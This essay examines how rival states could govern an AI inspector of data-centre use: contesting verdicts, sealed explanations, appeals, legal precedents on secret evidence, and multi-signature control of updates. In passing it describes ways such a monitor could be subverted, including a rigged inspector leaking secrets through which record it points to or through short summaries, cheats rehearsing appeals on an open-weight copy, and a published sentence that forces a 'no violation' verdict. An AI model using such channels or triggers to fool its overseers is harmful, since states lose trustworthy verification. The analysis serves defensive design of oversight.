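Suppose an alarm holds up after both readings in the sealed room, and the inspector reports that a customer in one state's data centre has run a covert influence campaign. The accused state denies it. The inspecting state has seen only the word "violation", so it has no evidence to show its allies, and the accused state has nothing specific to answer. Publishing the records might settle the argument, but the accused state accepted the inspector only because the inspector would keep them secret.

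Seismologists could check the 1997 accusation against Russia with their own recordings, but nobody outside the sealed room could check an AI inspector's verdict in the same way. The states therefore need a way to contest a verdict while revealing as little as possible.

### Cheating, a bug or a hardware fault

Some disputes begin before the inspector has judged anything. A record may not match its hash, a re-run may not reproduce the recorded answer, or the computers in the sealed room may produce different results. Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling cheating from a technical fault the *attribution problem*. Cankaya wants the states to learn the typical false alarms through testing, and to agree on an investigation that always ends by attributing the problem to either a technical error or malice. But the design does not specify how investigators would decide between the two.

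They would have some useful clues.

| What investigators find | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The mismatch disappears when the computers repeat the check | A passing fault in the sealed room |
| The record fits its hash after one bit is changed back | Damage in storage |
| One word differs, and the permitted model would have written everything after it | A passing fault in the AI server |
| Test records that both states prepared also fail | A bug in the checking software |
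| Every customer's answers from one server fail | A damaged chip or a wrong setting |
| Failures follow certain customers from server to server | Cheating |

The storage test takes seconds, because a batch of 8 kilobytes contains only about 64,000 bits and a computer can flip each one in turn and recompute the hash. A state that has replaced propaganda with harmless text can't blame storage damage, because its new text will differ from the original in far more than one bit.

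A cheat might run banned work on one server and then claim that the server is faulty. Investigators should therefore seal the machine and give it fresh requests, since a damaged chip will probably go wrong again. They should also compare the number of unexplained mismatches with the number in a trial period. If honest operation produced two a week on average, eight or more would occur by chance in only about one week in 900.

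### A ladder of disclosure

None of this helps when the records are genuine but the states disagree about what they mean. Suppose the inspector flags 500 fake posts that a university says it generated to train a propaganda filter. The states can examine the case in steps and stop as soon as they resolve the dispute.

| Step | Who decides to take it | What the inspecting state can learn |
|---|---|---|
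| Run the inspector again | Nobody, because it is automatic | Nothing, if the result stays in the sealed room |
| Have a second model read the records | Nobody, because it is automatic | One verdict |
| Give the accused state a sealed explanation | Nobody, because it follows every reported violation | Nothing beyond the verdict |
| Let cleared human reviewers read the records | Either state | One of a few agreed findings, plus anything the reviewers leak |
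| Release a summary or extracts to named outsiders | The accused state | Everything in the released text, permanently |

Running the same model again on the same evidence can expose a temporary fault, but the model will repeat any misjudgement. A second model may correct the misjudgement, though different models often make the same mistakes.

The sealed explanation is probably the most valuable step. It tells the accused state which of its own records caused the alarm and which parts of the violation test they met. Cankaya suggests that a non-compliance report could point to the hashes of the suspicious data. If both states received that pointer, a rigged inspector could send up to 22 bits by choosing which of 5 million records to point to. The full explanation should therefore go only to the accused state. The inspecting state should receive a hash of it, so that nobody can change the explanation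 later.

Rowstron's experiment shows why a company needs to know the reasons for a verdict. Agentic Witnessing concluded that the cryptography in a program called bpftime was not all correct, and its written verdict described insecure custom code. Google's coding tool, which had full access to the program, found only correct use of a standard library. A company told only "no" would not know what to dispute, but if it were also told the reason, it could point to the relevant file.

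The explanation should leave out the model's full reasoning, which could help a dishonest state disguise its next campaign.

Human reviewers are useful when the model has misunderstood a situation that a person would recognise. They could read the records in the sealed room and sign one of four findings: violation, no violation, unclear rule or insufficient records. The signed finding would reveal at most two bits of information, but the reviewers would still remember what they had read, and no filter can remove that. The accused state might still release some text if it thinks outsiders will otherwise believe the accusation.

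### Appealing inside the box

The Auditor in a box developers propose an appeal that keeps the new evidence secret too. After an alarm, the accused party has a fixed time to submit more context or propose a new question of the same kind whose answer should clear it. For example, the university might submit its research plan, or ask the inspector to check whether the university fed the 500 posts into a filter. A model judges the appeal inside the protected computer, using prompts that both sides signed in advance. This prevents the accused party from using the appeal to smuggle data out and the inspecting party from using it to widen the inspection.

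A dishonest party could keep changing its story until the model accepted it. If each version had an independent 5% chance of fooling the model, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time. To address this, the developers use a public ledger that nobody can edit to record every appeal and whether it succeeded. A long series of rejections should distinguish a cheat from an honest party, whose ledger should show an occasional correction.

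The ledger has two weaknesses. The model is open-weight, so a cheat can practise its appeal on its own copy and submit only a version that works. The model also writes a summary of a few words for each successful appeal, which could carry secrets. Five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can hold 66 bits. The two states should replace these summaries with a list of eight standard reasons, which would limit each entry to three bits, and allow only two appeals per alarm. They could also keep the ledger private between them until a case ends, since a public entry might damage an innocent state.

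The whole procedure rests on the premise that a wrongly accused party has evidence of its innocence and a guilty one does not. That is plausible for the university, but it fails in several other cases:

- A novelist who asked for some angry posts and wrote the rest of the book by hand may have left nothing else in the data centre.
- A military customer may have a legitimate explanation that its government won't show even to the sealed computers.
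- Exiles who post under false names may agree with their accusers about every fact and disagree about the rule.
- A party accused because of a software bug may need evidence that only the software's owner holds.

A guilty customer can also invent an excuse, because a language model can write several chapters of a fake novel in minutes. The inspector should give more weight to records whose hashes predate the alarm, but a careful cheat will prepare an excuse before starting the campaign.

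Some invented but reasonable numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an alarm leaves a 24% chance that the state is cheating, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that 90% of innocent states can clear themselves and 20% of guilty ones can fake an excuse. After a failed appeal, the chance of cheating is

0.24 × 0.8 / (0.24 × 0.8 + 0.76 × 0.1) ≈ 72%

In this case, there is still more than a one-in-four chance that the state is innocent after its appeal fails. A failed appeal would prove guilt if the developers' premise were always true.

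### Who can open the record

Agentic Witnessing would give the accused party much of what it needs to defend itself in court. The company keeps the inspector's encrypted account of its reasoning and an "evidence locker", Rowstron's term for a log of every message exchanged during the inspection. Rowstron expects a company to use these records if a legal case requires them. A judge could see what the inspector read and how it explained its answer, and use the hash chain to check that nobody had altered the messages.

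Only the company holds the key to the inspector's account. It can open the account if it shows that the inspector misread a file, and claim to have lost the key if it shows that somebody planted text to mislead the inspector. A court can order a company to open the account and draw its own conclusions if the company refuses, but rival states usually have no such court.

It may be better to keep the whole key in the sealed room than to give each state half, because the accused state could withhold its half to hide an unhelpful record. The computers in the room would open the record for cleared reviewers whenever either state lodged a formal dispute, and the accused state's rival would still never see the contents.

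### Special advocates and secret evidence

British courts have almost three decades of experience with a similar problem. In a *closed material procedure*, a judge may rely on evidence that one side never sees. A *special advocate*, a lawyer with security clearance, sees it and argues for the excluded side. Chamberlain (2026) explains in *Al-Libi v Home Office* that special advocates represent that side's interests but don't take instructions from it.

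The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the retired judge Duncan Ouseley, recounts the government's argument that this was better than the alternatives. Ministers described the choice as justice through a closed procedure "or no justice at all". Under the older system, a court could protect secret evidence only by excluding it from the case. The government might then have to pay a claimant because it couldn't use its best defence, and the public would never learn whether the claim was true.

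In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial. It decided that a special advocate can do little for detainees who don't know enough about the accusation to give useful instructions. For example, detainees who know they are accused of attending a training camp at a certain place and time can offer an alibi without learning who informed on them.

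Five detainees had received details of this kind, such as the dates and places of meetings, and lost their complaints about the procedure. Four others won. Two of them knew about money they had supposedly raised but not about the evidence linking it to terrorism, and the other two had received little more than a general claim that they belonged to extremist groups. A bare report of "violation" resembles that general claim, while a sealed explanation that identifies the customer, the dates and the relevant parts of the test is closer to the training-camp example.

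Courts don't always require so much disclosure. The European court later found that special advocates were a sufficient safeguard in a case about private life, according to the legal blog Strasbourg Observers. Inner Temple Library's *Policing Disclosure* (2026) reports a British ruling that neither the higher standard nor an intermediate one applies when officers seize and search a phone under a terrorism law. But the legal charity JUSTICE (2015) argued to the European court that special advocates cannot make up for withholding the essential case and the reasons for the decision.

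The two states can be more generous with detail than a British court. There, the government makes the accusation and holds the secret evidence, whereas in the data centre the accused state already has the records and its accuser has never seen them. A detailed accusation therefore reveals little to the accused state, and the inspecting state is the side that most needs a special advocate. Its advocate could read the records in the sealed room and argue that they meet the violation test, without taking any notes out.

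Such an advocate must be independent of the host. Some early British detainees refused to take part because the government's senior legal advisers had appointed their special advocates. Since the mid-2000s, excluded people have almost always chosen their own advocates from security-cleared lawyers. The inspecting state could likewise choose from a list of people the inspected state has already approved.

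Even well-chosen advocates need resources. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reports that in April 2024, 25 special advocates, most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, refused new appointments over defects in the system and complained that the government had failed to provide proper support. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024), a special advocate for over 20 years, was disappointed that the government rejected some important recommendations when it finally answered Ouseley's review.

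They also need control of their papers. In January 2026, while the special advocate Rachel Toney was out, government staff opened Toney's safe, removed documents and deleted notes from a laptop. Toney had been using files from an earlier case to argue successfully for wider disclosure. Solicitors Journal's *Al-Uzaybi v Home Office*, an account of the same judgment, reports that the staff included a member of the opposing legal team. Chamberlain ruled that Toney should have asked permission to reuse the files, but would have granted it. The judge also criticised the opposing team's involvement and the government's claim that it owned the notes.

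Reviewers in a data centre would be even more exposed, because they would work inside the accused state's building. They should keep their notes in a safe that opens only with a key from each state, and give both states a hash of the notes at the end of each day.

### When officials trusted the software

British Post Office managers ran local branches with an accounting system called Horizon, which sometimes showed that money was missing when it wasn't. More than 900 of them were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015. English courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. The side using computer evidence once had to prove that the computer was working correctly, but Parliament repealed that rule after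 complaints that it could make prosecutions fail on technical grounds, according to the Law Gazette.

People disagree about how much the presumption was to blame. BCS, the British professional body for computing, quotes the ministry's view that the injustice came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which stopped the managers from challenging Horizon. Both explanations matter for an AI inspector, because a presumption that the software is right makes the accused party prove a fault, and non-disclosure withholds the evidence that party would need.

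The rise in convictions was a warning. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, counts 90 in the previous 11 years, so the yearly rate rose more than sixfold. Parliament quashed the later convictions in May 2024. The two states should agree that a sudden rise in reported violations triggers a check of the inspector as well as of the accused state.

Michigan's unemployment agency made a related mistake between 2013 and 2015, when its software accused people of fraud. The software sent many of them questions through online accounts they no longer used, and could treat a failure to reply as guilt. The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings the software had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. The error rate was 44% in another 31,206 cases where staff had played some part. Human involvement may have helped, but it was a poor safeguard when staff were working with the same bad accusations.

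### From suspicion to a finding in arms control

Arms-control treaties usually separate the people who collect evidence from those who decide whether a state has broken the rules. IAEA inspectors report suspected non-compliance to the agency's director general, who passes the report to a board of governments. The board can tell the state to correct the problem and can report it to the UN Security Council.

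The Chemical Weapons Convention has more steps. A state that sees something suspicious can first ask the other state to explain it, and must get an answer within ten days. The suspicious state can also request a challenge inspection, which the treaty's executive council can block only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, but must then make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. The inspectors describe what they found, and the council considers whether the state broke the treaty.

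*Article X* of If Anyone Builds It's proposed AI treaty would require an executive council to approve a challenge inspection by majority vote. The inspected state would have to give access within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Both the accuser and the accused would approve the inspectors, who could pass on only information relevant to the treaty.

A two-state agreement can't work by majority vote, because each state would vote for itself. The states could add a neutral member who decides only whether the records meet the violation test. The governments would still decide how to respond.

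### Minimum terms for an agreement

The inspecting state should carry the burden of proof. It must show that a violation is likely enough to justify the response it wants, and that the inspector was working properly. Relevant evidence includes the model's hash, its recent error rate and the match between the three computers. The accused state must produce any record it has committed to. If it can't, it has broken the rule on keeping records, but the missing record alone doesn't prove that it ran a campaign.

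Deadlines should leave time to find evidence but be short enough that the outcome still matters. The states might allow one day for the re-run and sealed explanation, ten days for an appeal, and 30 days for human review. If the accused state doesn't reply, the case should go to the reviewers, and nobody should treat its silence as a confession. A campaign could affect an election before the 41 days are over, so the host should pause the customer's suspicious requests during the dispute. If the customer is found innocent, the host should restore the service and pay compensation.

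An alarm should also stop the deletion of the customer's records, the hashes and the signed plan. The inspector can still erase its memory after every run, as the rules require, because exact replay can recreate the inspection if the states keep the inputs, model, settings and random seed. The states should also seal the computers involved and use spare ones until the dispute ends.

No verdict should trigger a penalty automatically. The inspector can show that somebody used the data centre for a banned purpose, but a private customer may have done this without the state's knowledge. The reviewers should decide separately whether the banned use took place and whether the state ordered it, or knew about it and failed to stop it. If the state didn't know, closing the customer's account and reporting any related accounts may be enough.

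## Deciding who may update the inspector

Suppose the reviewers accept that the university made its 500 fake posts to train a propaganda filter. A month later, somebody deletes the sentence in the inspector's prompt that exempts research. The same posts now count as a violation, although the treaty both governments signed has not changed. If the other side can edit the prompt, it can undo a successful appeal.

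### Five ways to change the rules

| What can change | Who controls it by default | What a small change could do |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The company that built it, or the host that loads it | A new version reads the same rule more broadly |
| The prompt | Whoever runs the inspection software | "At least 20 messages" becomes "at least 200" |
| The rule list | The office that maintains it | A banned model joins the list of permitted ones |
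| The signing keys | The software's developer | The machine accepts an update that neither state has seen |
| The firmware, a chip's built-in software | The chip maker | The chip reports the wrong hash for the software it runs |

A signed inspection plan fixes the model and the prompt, so changing either should require new signatures from both states. But this works only if the machine rejects anything unsigned, which depends on the keys and the firmware.

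Changing the model is a bit like replacing the judge, but people can easily overlook it because no wording changes. If the model runs on its maker's servers, as in Rowstron's prototype, the maker could replace it between two inspections without telling either party.

The signing keys matter most, because their holder can approve a new version of everything else. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes how this works in cars. The manufacturer's root key authorises lesser keys, which sign the firmware that cars download. Anyone who compromised the signing process could send malicious firmware to many cars, and each would accept it as genuine.

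Firmware updates are awkward because the states need the chip maker's security fixes, but every fix is new code from a company that at least one state distrusts.

### A frozen inspector or a flexible one

The two states could forbid all changes. This has worked fairly well for chemical weapons. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that the inspection procedures of 1997 largely still hold because the weapons have not fundamentally changed. They expect that inspectors of AI would have to revise their procedures continuously, because AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. An inspector that could not be updated would soon be reading propaganda disguised by much newer models. Its security flaws would also remain unfixed after they became widely known.

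At the other extreme, the states could let one technical office update the inspector whenever it liked. The office could respond to a new way of hiding violations within hours. It could also widen the test to cover work that one government dislikes, or narrow it to spare an ally, and the only sign might be a change in the number of violations reported.

Rival governments need a way to update the inspector quickly enough to keep up with cheats but slowly enough for both to examine each change.

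### The chemical-weapons database

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has dealt with a version of this problem for almost three decades. Its inspectors visit chemical plants to check for undeclared substances listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and plant owners worry that a full chemical analysis would reveal their trade secrets.

*Chemical Analysis in Verification* (Forman and Gregg, 2014) describes how inspectors can identify listed chemicals without seeing what else is in a sample. Their main instrument separates the sample into its components and records an identifying spectrum for each one. Software then compares the spectra with a reference database and shows only the chemicals it finds there. In one example, it distinguished two closely related nerve agents whose main fragments were identical, each with a match of 97 out of 100. The main instrument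 had this restricted mode, but in 2014 several of the smaller portable ones did not.

The database therefore does much the same job as an AI inspector's rule list. Someone who could edit it freely might add an entry that makes the instrument recognise a company's secret product, or delete one to hide a nerve agent.

OPCW's *Procedures for the Evaluation of Data to Be Included* (2024) prevents any one office from doing either:

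1. A laboratory submits measurements of a chemical, with details of how it made them.
2. At least three specialists in the technique review the data and must agree to accept them.
3. The specialists' group proposes the data to the organisation's director-general, who proposes them to the Executive Council, a body of member states.
4. The Council decides whether to add them to the database.

The permanent staff can correct misprints and minor errors alone, but they can't add a chemical.

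OPCW's *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Non-Scheduled Chemicals* (2025) records one such decision. Before the vote, any member state could ask for copies of the data and raise concerns. None did, and the Council approved 25 entries. OPCW's *Lists of Approved Data Recommended for Removal* (2025) shows that the Council removed another 25, mostly duplicates, through the same process on the same day.

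The new entries covered chemicals relevant to the treaty but not on its lists, such as riot-control agents and substances left behind when nerve agents break down. These entries could reveal a hidden weapons programme but could also widen an inspection beyond what states agreed to. Inspectors may therefore use this part of the database only if the inspected state consents. According to OPCW (2026), they can also select a subset of the data during an inspection.

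The two AI states could copy this separation between what an inspector can recognise and what it may look for on a given day. For example, they could certify a model that recognises both propaganda and fraud but let it report only propaganda until they agree on a test for fraud.

The chemical procedure is slow. Some of the data that the Council approved in July 2025 came from an expert meeting in September 2024, and the OPCW released the updated database in January 2026. Those 16 months could be a whole cycle of AI development. The experts can also approve some data between meetings, by e-mail or telephone, but the laboratory must then supply more evidence, and an objection from any member of the group blocks the data.

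Limiting the inspector can also cause it to miss violations. OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis* warns that the database may lack the chemical a plant is making, and that restricted mode can stop chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample. When the OPCW investigates an alleged chemical attack, it doesn't limit the analysis to listed chemicals. The rival states might similarly allow a broader search after strong evidence of a violation, as long as they agree in advance on what counts as strong evidence.

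### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. The phone would compute a *perceptual hash* of each photo, a fingerprint that stays the same if someone resizes or crops the image, and compare it with an encrypted list of hashes of the known images. Apple would learn nothing about the matches until an account had about 30 of them. Its staff would then look at low-resolution copies and report confirmed abuse.

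Critics objected that Apple's system for detecting abuse images could search for anything. 9to5Mac (2021) gave the example of a repressive government supplying a list that included the "Tank Man" photograph from Tiananmen Square, which China censors. The computer scientist Steven Murdoch explained in *Apple letting the content-scanning genie out of the bottle* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021) that cryptography protected some parts of the system, but only Apple's own policy limited the list to abuse images. A government could change that policy by law, and Apple would then have to obey or leave the country. Apple would not tell Murdoch which it would do.

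Apple first replied by promising to refuse any government's request to expand the system, as it had refused earlier demands to weaken its users' privacy (*Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions*, 2021).

Apple (2021) also described technical safeguards. Apple would add an image's hash to its list only if at least two child-safety organisations, in countries with different governments, had supplied it independently. The list would be part of the phone's operating system, which is the same worldwide, so Apple could not send one user a special version. Apple would publish a hash of the whole list so that users could compare it with the one on their phones, and outside auditors could check that the list contained only entries from the participating organisations. If an unrelated image got onto the list anyway, Apple's reviewers would see that it showed no abuse and would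 not report the user.

These safeguards would have made it hard for a single government to secretly add an image to the list. Two governments working together could have done so more easily, though they would still have needed to get past the reviewers.

But all the safeguards protected the list, and Apple alone controlled the software that enforced them. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that Apple needed only a software update to expand the scanning to text, voice and video. An update could also have dropped the requirement for two organisations. Users could have learned from the published hash that the list had changed, but not which images Apple had added. The blog Educated Guesswork noted that Apple could replace a second matching test without changing anyone's phone software, because that test would have run on Apple's servers.

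Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, according to MacRumors' *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos* (2022). Apple said that companies could protect children without combing through personal data. When a campaign group asked it to reconsider the following year, Apple (2023) made much the same argument as its critics had. It asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured a tool for one kind of surveillance to look for political activity or religion. It also warned that building a system for one government could lead others to demand their own versions.

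Apple never used the system, so nobody knows whether governments would have tried to widen the list or whether Apple would have resisted. The case still shows why the two states need joint control over the software that reads the list, even if they compile the list together.

### Who can object

Arms-control agreements have often given states less power to challenge findings than to inspect. At a 2026 hackathon run by the AI safety group Apart Research, a team coded 128 agreements from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for the authority to inspect, the burden of reporting and complying, and the power to challenge a finding. The authority to inspect and the burden of compliance rose almost together, while the power to challenge lagged behind.

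The team also found that inspection and heavy obligations were concentrated in two-party agreements, while broader agreements gave states more opportunities to consult each other but weaker powers to inspect. An international body for AI could therefore give most countries a forum for complaints while a few powerful ones kept control of inspections and of what counts as compliance.

This is a warning, not a general rule about treaties, because the coding records only whether a mechanism exists, not how well it works or whom it affects. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, looks fairly mild under this coding, although it places most of the burden of inspection on states without nuclear weapons. The 128 agreements are also a poor guide to software updates, since most of their inspections relied on people and fixed instruments.

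Still, updates could easily make the imbalance worse. A state can appeal against a verdict because it knows about it, but it may learn of an update only when its records start failing inspection, which is too late to object. Both states should therefore receive the full text of every proposed change, a test copy of the new version, and time to try it.

A good trial would run the old and new versions side by side in the sealed room for four weeks. Both would judge the same weekly sample of 5 million workloads, for a total of 20 million. The joint committee would examine the records on which the two versions disagreed, starting with the most serious, and decide whether the new version had corrected a mistake or changed the rule. If it had changed the rule, the proposal would need to go back to the negotiators.

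### How many signatures

Cryptography can make an update impossible to install without several parties' consent. *Governable AI* (2025) describes a procedure for a system that enforces rules on an AI. Each authorised person has a small hardware device containing a private key that never leaves it. A computer calculates a hash of the new rules, and the device signs the hash. The enforcing system then recalculates the hash, checks the signatures, and loads the rules only if at least *M* of the *N* authorised people have signed.

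One weak point in this procedure is the computer between the person and the device. If someone has tampered with that computer, it can display one set of rules and send the device the hash of another. Each signer should therefore calculate the hash on a separate machine before signing.

Suppose the two states create five keys. Each state holds two, and a neutral country holds the fifth. If an update needs *k* signatures out of *n*, a group can block it by withholding

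*n* − *k* + 1

signatures. (*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) The last column below assumes that each key has a separate 2% chance of getting lost or destroyed in a year.

| Signatures needed | Who can push a change through | Keys needed to block | Yearly chance that lost keys stop all updates |
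|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One state and the neutral country | 3 | 0.008% |
| 4 | Only a group that includes both states | 2 | 0.4% |
| 5 | Only all five holders together | 1 | 9.6% |

If an update needs only three signatures, one state can win over the neutral country and rewrite the test against its rival. It could also do this without the neutral country by bribing one of its rival's key holders or stealing one of their keys. No state that worries about hostile updates should accept a three-signature rule.

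If an update requires all five signatures, the neutral country can block any change alone, even one that both states want. It could demand favours in return for signing. Losing a single key would also make it impossible to update the inspector.

Requiring four keys is the best of the three options. Each state can block an update by withholding both of its keys, and the neutral country can't block one that both states support. But one state and the neutral country could pass an update with only one of the other state's two keys. If that state split its keys between two ministries that disagreed, its rival would need to persuade only one of them. The states could prevent this by requiring both keys from each side, but then losing any of those four keys would stop all updates.

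In Cankaya's three-computer design, a state could refuse to install a properly signed update on its own computer, and the resulting disagreements would delay verdicts. This would give the inspected state a veto in practice, whatever the signature rule. The treaty should therefore set a deadline for installing an approved update and treat a refusal as a violation.

The approval rule should depend on the kind of update. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes secure processors that check how people use AI chips, suggests requiring more signatures for bigger changes. It also notes that an update can change who approves later updates. Such updates are the most dangerous, because if three signatures were enough to change the list of signers, one state and the neutral country could remove the other state's keys and then approve any update they wanted.

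The two states might use these requirements:

| Change | Signatures | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current version for another three months | 3 | Both states have already approved it |
| Pause the inspector for up to two weeks | 3 | The recorded hashes remain available for later audits |
| Replace the model, the prompt or other software | 4 | Either state could lose from it |
| Add a new kind of banned use | 5, after the governments amend the treaty | It widens the agreement |
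| Replace a lost key with one for the same holder | 4 | Requiring all five would be impossible |
| Change who holds the keys or how many must sign | 5 | It affects every later decision |

Four holders could exploit the rule for replacing a lost key by falsely declaring the neutral country's key lost and issuing a new one to a friendlier official. The neutral government should have to confirm any replacement of its key in person.

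### Logs, matching builds and expiry dates

Signatures show who approved a file, but the signers also need to know what is in it. A *reproducible build* turns source code into exactly the same program file every time. Ordinary builds may insert the date or a folder name, which changes the hash. If both states and the neutral country build the update separately and get the same hash, they know that the program matches the code they read, though all three can still miss a backdoor in that code. Rounding differences make a newly trained model hard to reproduce exactly, so it needs training records and fresh certification instead.

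A public log would make secret updates much harder. Each entry would contain the version number, date, purpose, hash and signatures, and a hash chain would link the entries. The machine would reject any update missing from the log. Without this requirement, the log would show only the updates somebody chose to publish. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explains that proving someone did not sign an update is much harder than proving that they did, because proving they did not would probably require evidence from every device that holds the private key.

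While a version of the inspector is in use, the log could show only hashes of its full prompts and model parameters, because publishing them in full would help cheats practise evading it. The full prompts and parameters could be published after that version is retired. The rules should be public from the start.

Expiry dates force the states to review the inspector regularly, but they also give states leverage over one another. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers chips that lose functionality unless their owners install an agreed update, for example every three months. If every major power had to sign each update, any one of them could threaten to lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign. A power that had secretly bypassed the restrictions on its own chips would have the most to gain from this. The paper therefore suggests that a majority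 could extend the current version when negotiations fail.

An expired inspector is less disruptive, because the data centre can keep running without it. But a state that is breaking the rules might welcome a long gap in inspections. If three signatures are enough to extend the current version, one state and the neutral country could prevent that gap.

A state that has learned how to fool the current version of the inspector will extend its use and veto every replacement. The states could limit extensions to two and then require human inspections until they agree on a new version. A state with something to hide would probably rather sign an update than admit human inspectors.

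They should also start using each new version in both data centres on the same day. Otherwise, one state could delay installation and face a weaker inspector than its rival does. For the same reason, the machine should block a return to any older version, even one whose signatures are still valid.

### Emergency patches

Suppose a researcher publishes a sentence that makes the inspector answer "no violation" for any record that contains it. Anyone running a campaign could then add that sentence to every request, so a four-week trial of a fix would be too slow.

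A common answer is to let a smaller group install an emergency patch and have everyone review it afterwards. This works between a regulator and a company because a court can cancel the verdict and order compensation if the regulator misuses the power.

Installing a patch before reviewing it is riskier between rival states, because a later review can reverse a false verdict but can't undo the leak of a secret. A malicious patch might need only a few minutes to copy valuable records. The three-computer design reduces this risk, but a patch running on all three machines could still leak a secret through the verdict.

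The smaller group should therefore have the power to stop the inspector but not to run new code. Stopping it does less harm than it seems, because the repaired inspector can still audit the missing weeks. The main harm is delay, which matters if the campaign concerns an election a few days away. For such cases, the states could prepare and certify a spare model in advance. Switching to the spare needs no new code, so three signatures would be enough.

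After any pause, the states should publish what went wrong and rerun recent audits with the repaired inspector, because the flaw may have helped a state cheat for months before it became public.

### Whether an AI inspector spreads power or hides it

Supporters of AI inspectors see them as a way to get security without creating a powerful central authority. Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* makes this case for systems whose permissions people can revoke. The argument is strongest for the everyday use of information. A human inspectorate that read 5 million private records a week would give its staff plenty of material for blackmail or spying. An AI inspector that reports only violations gives officials no way to ask about a particular customer.

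Critics can answer that this moves the power instead of removing it. An official who can't read any record may still decide what the inspector looks for in all of them. Changing how a large human inspectorate behaves requires many people's cooperation, and some may refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. A new prompt changes every inspection at once, without anyone having to cooperate. The system also looks neutral, because the same machine applies the same words to everyone.

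Both sides have a point, and which is closer to the truth depends on the update rules. One advantage of software is that two versions of a prompt can be compared word by word, whereas human inspectors' habits can shift over several years without leaving any document. If updates need both states' signatures and appear in a log, the states can see and control changes far better than they could in a human inspectorate. If one office can update the inspector alone, that office gains a great deal of hidden power.

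Apple's plan and the chemical-weapons database differ in how much control those being inspected have over updates. An iPhone user could have noticed that the list had changed, but could not have seen the new entries or stopped the change. The only way to avoid it would have been to give up iCloud Photos. An OPCW member can see proposed data, object before the vote, and refuse the use of unlisted chemicals during an inspection of its own facilities.

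Joint signatures still protect only those who hold a key, and the exiles who post under false names have none. Their home government may want the inspector to find them, and the government that hosts them might agree in exchange for something else. The two states would then use all their keys to approve a change that harms the exiles. The neutral country could stop this if adding a new kind of banned use required all five signatures, though the two governments could pressure it.

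*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes a commercial system that needs customers' signatures for any wider monitoring, which would protect private customers more directly. Two states can't give every data centre customer a veto, because people running influence campaigns would use it. The states can instead publish the rules, announce any new ban before it takes effect, and let customers challenge the ban in the courts of the country where they live.
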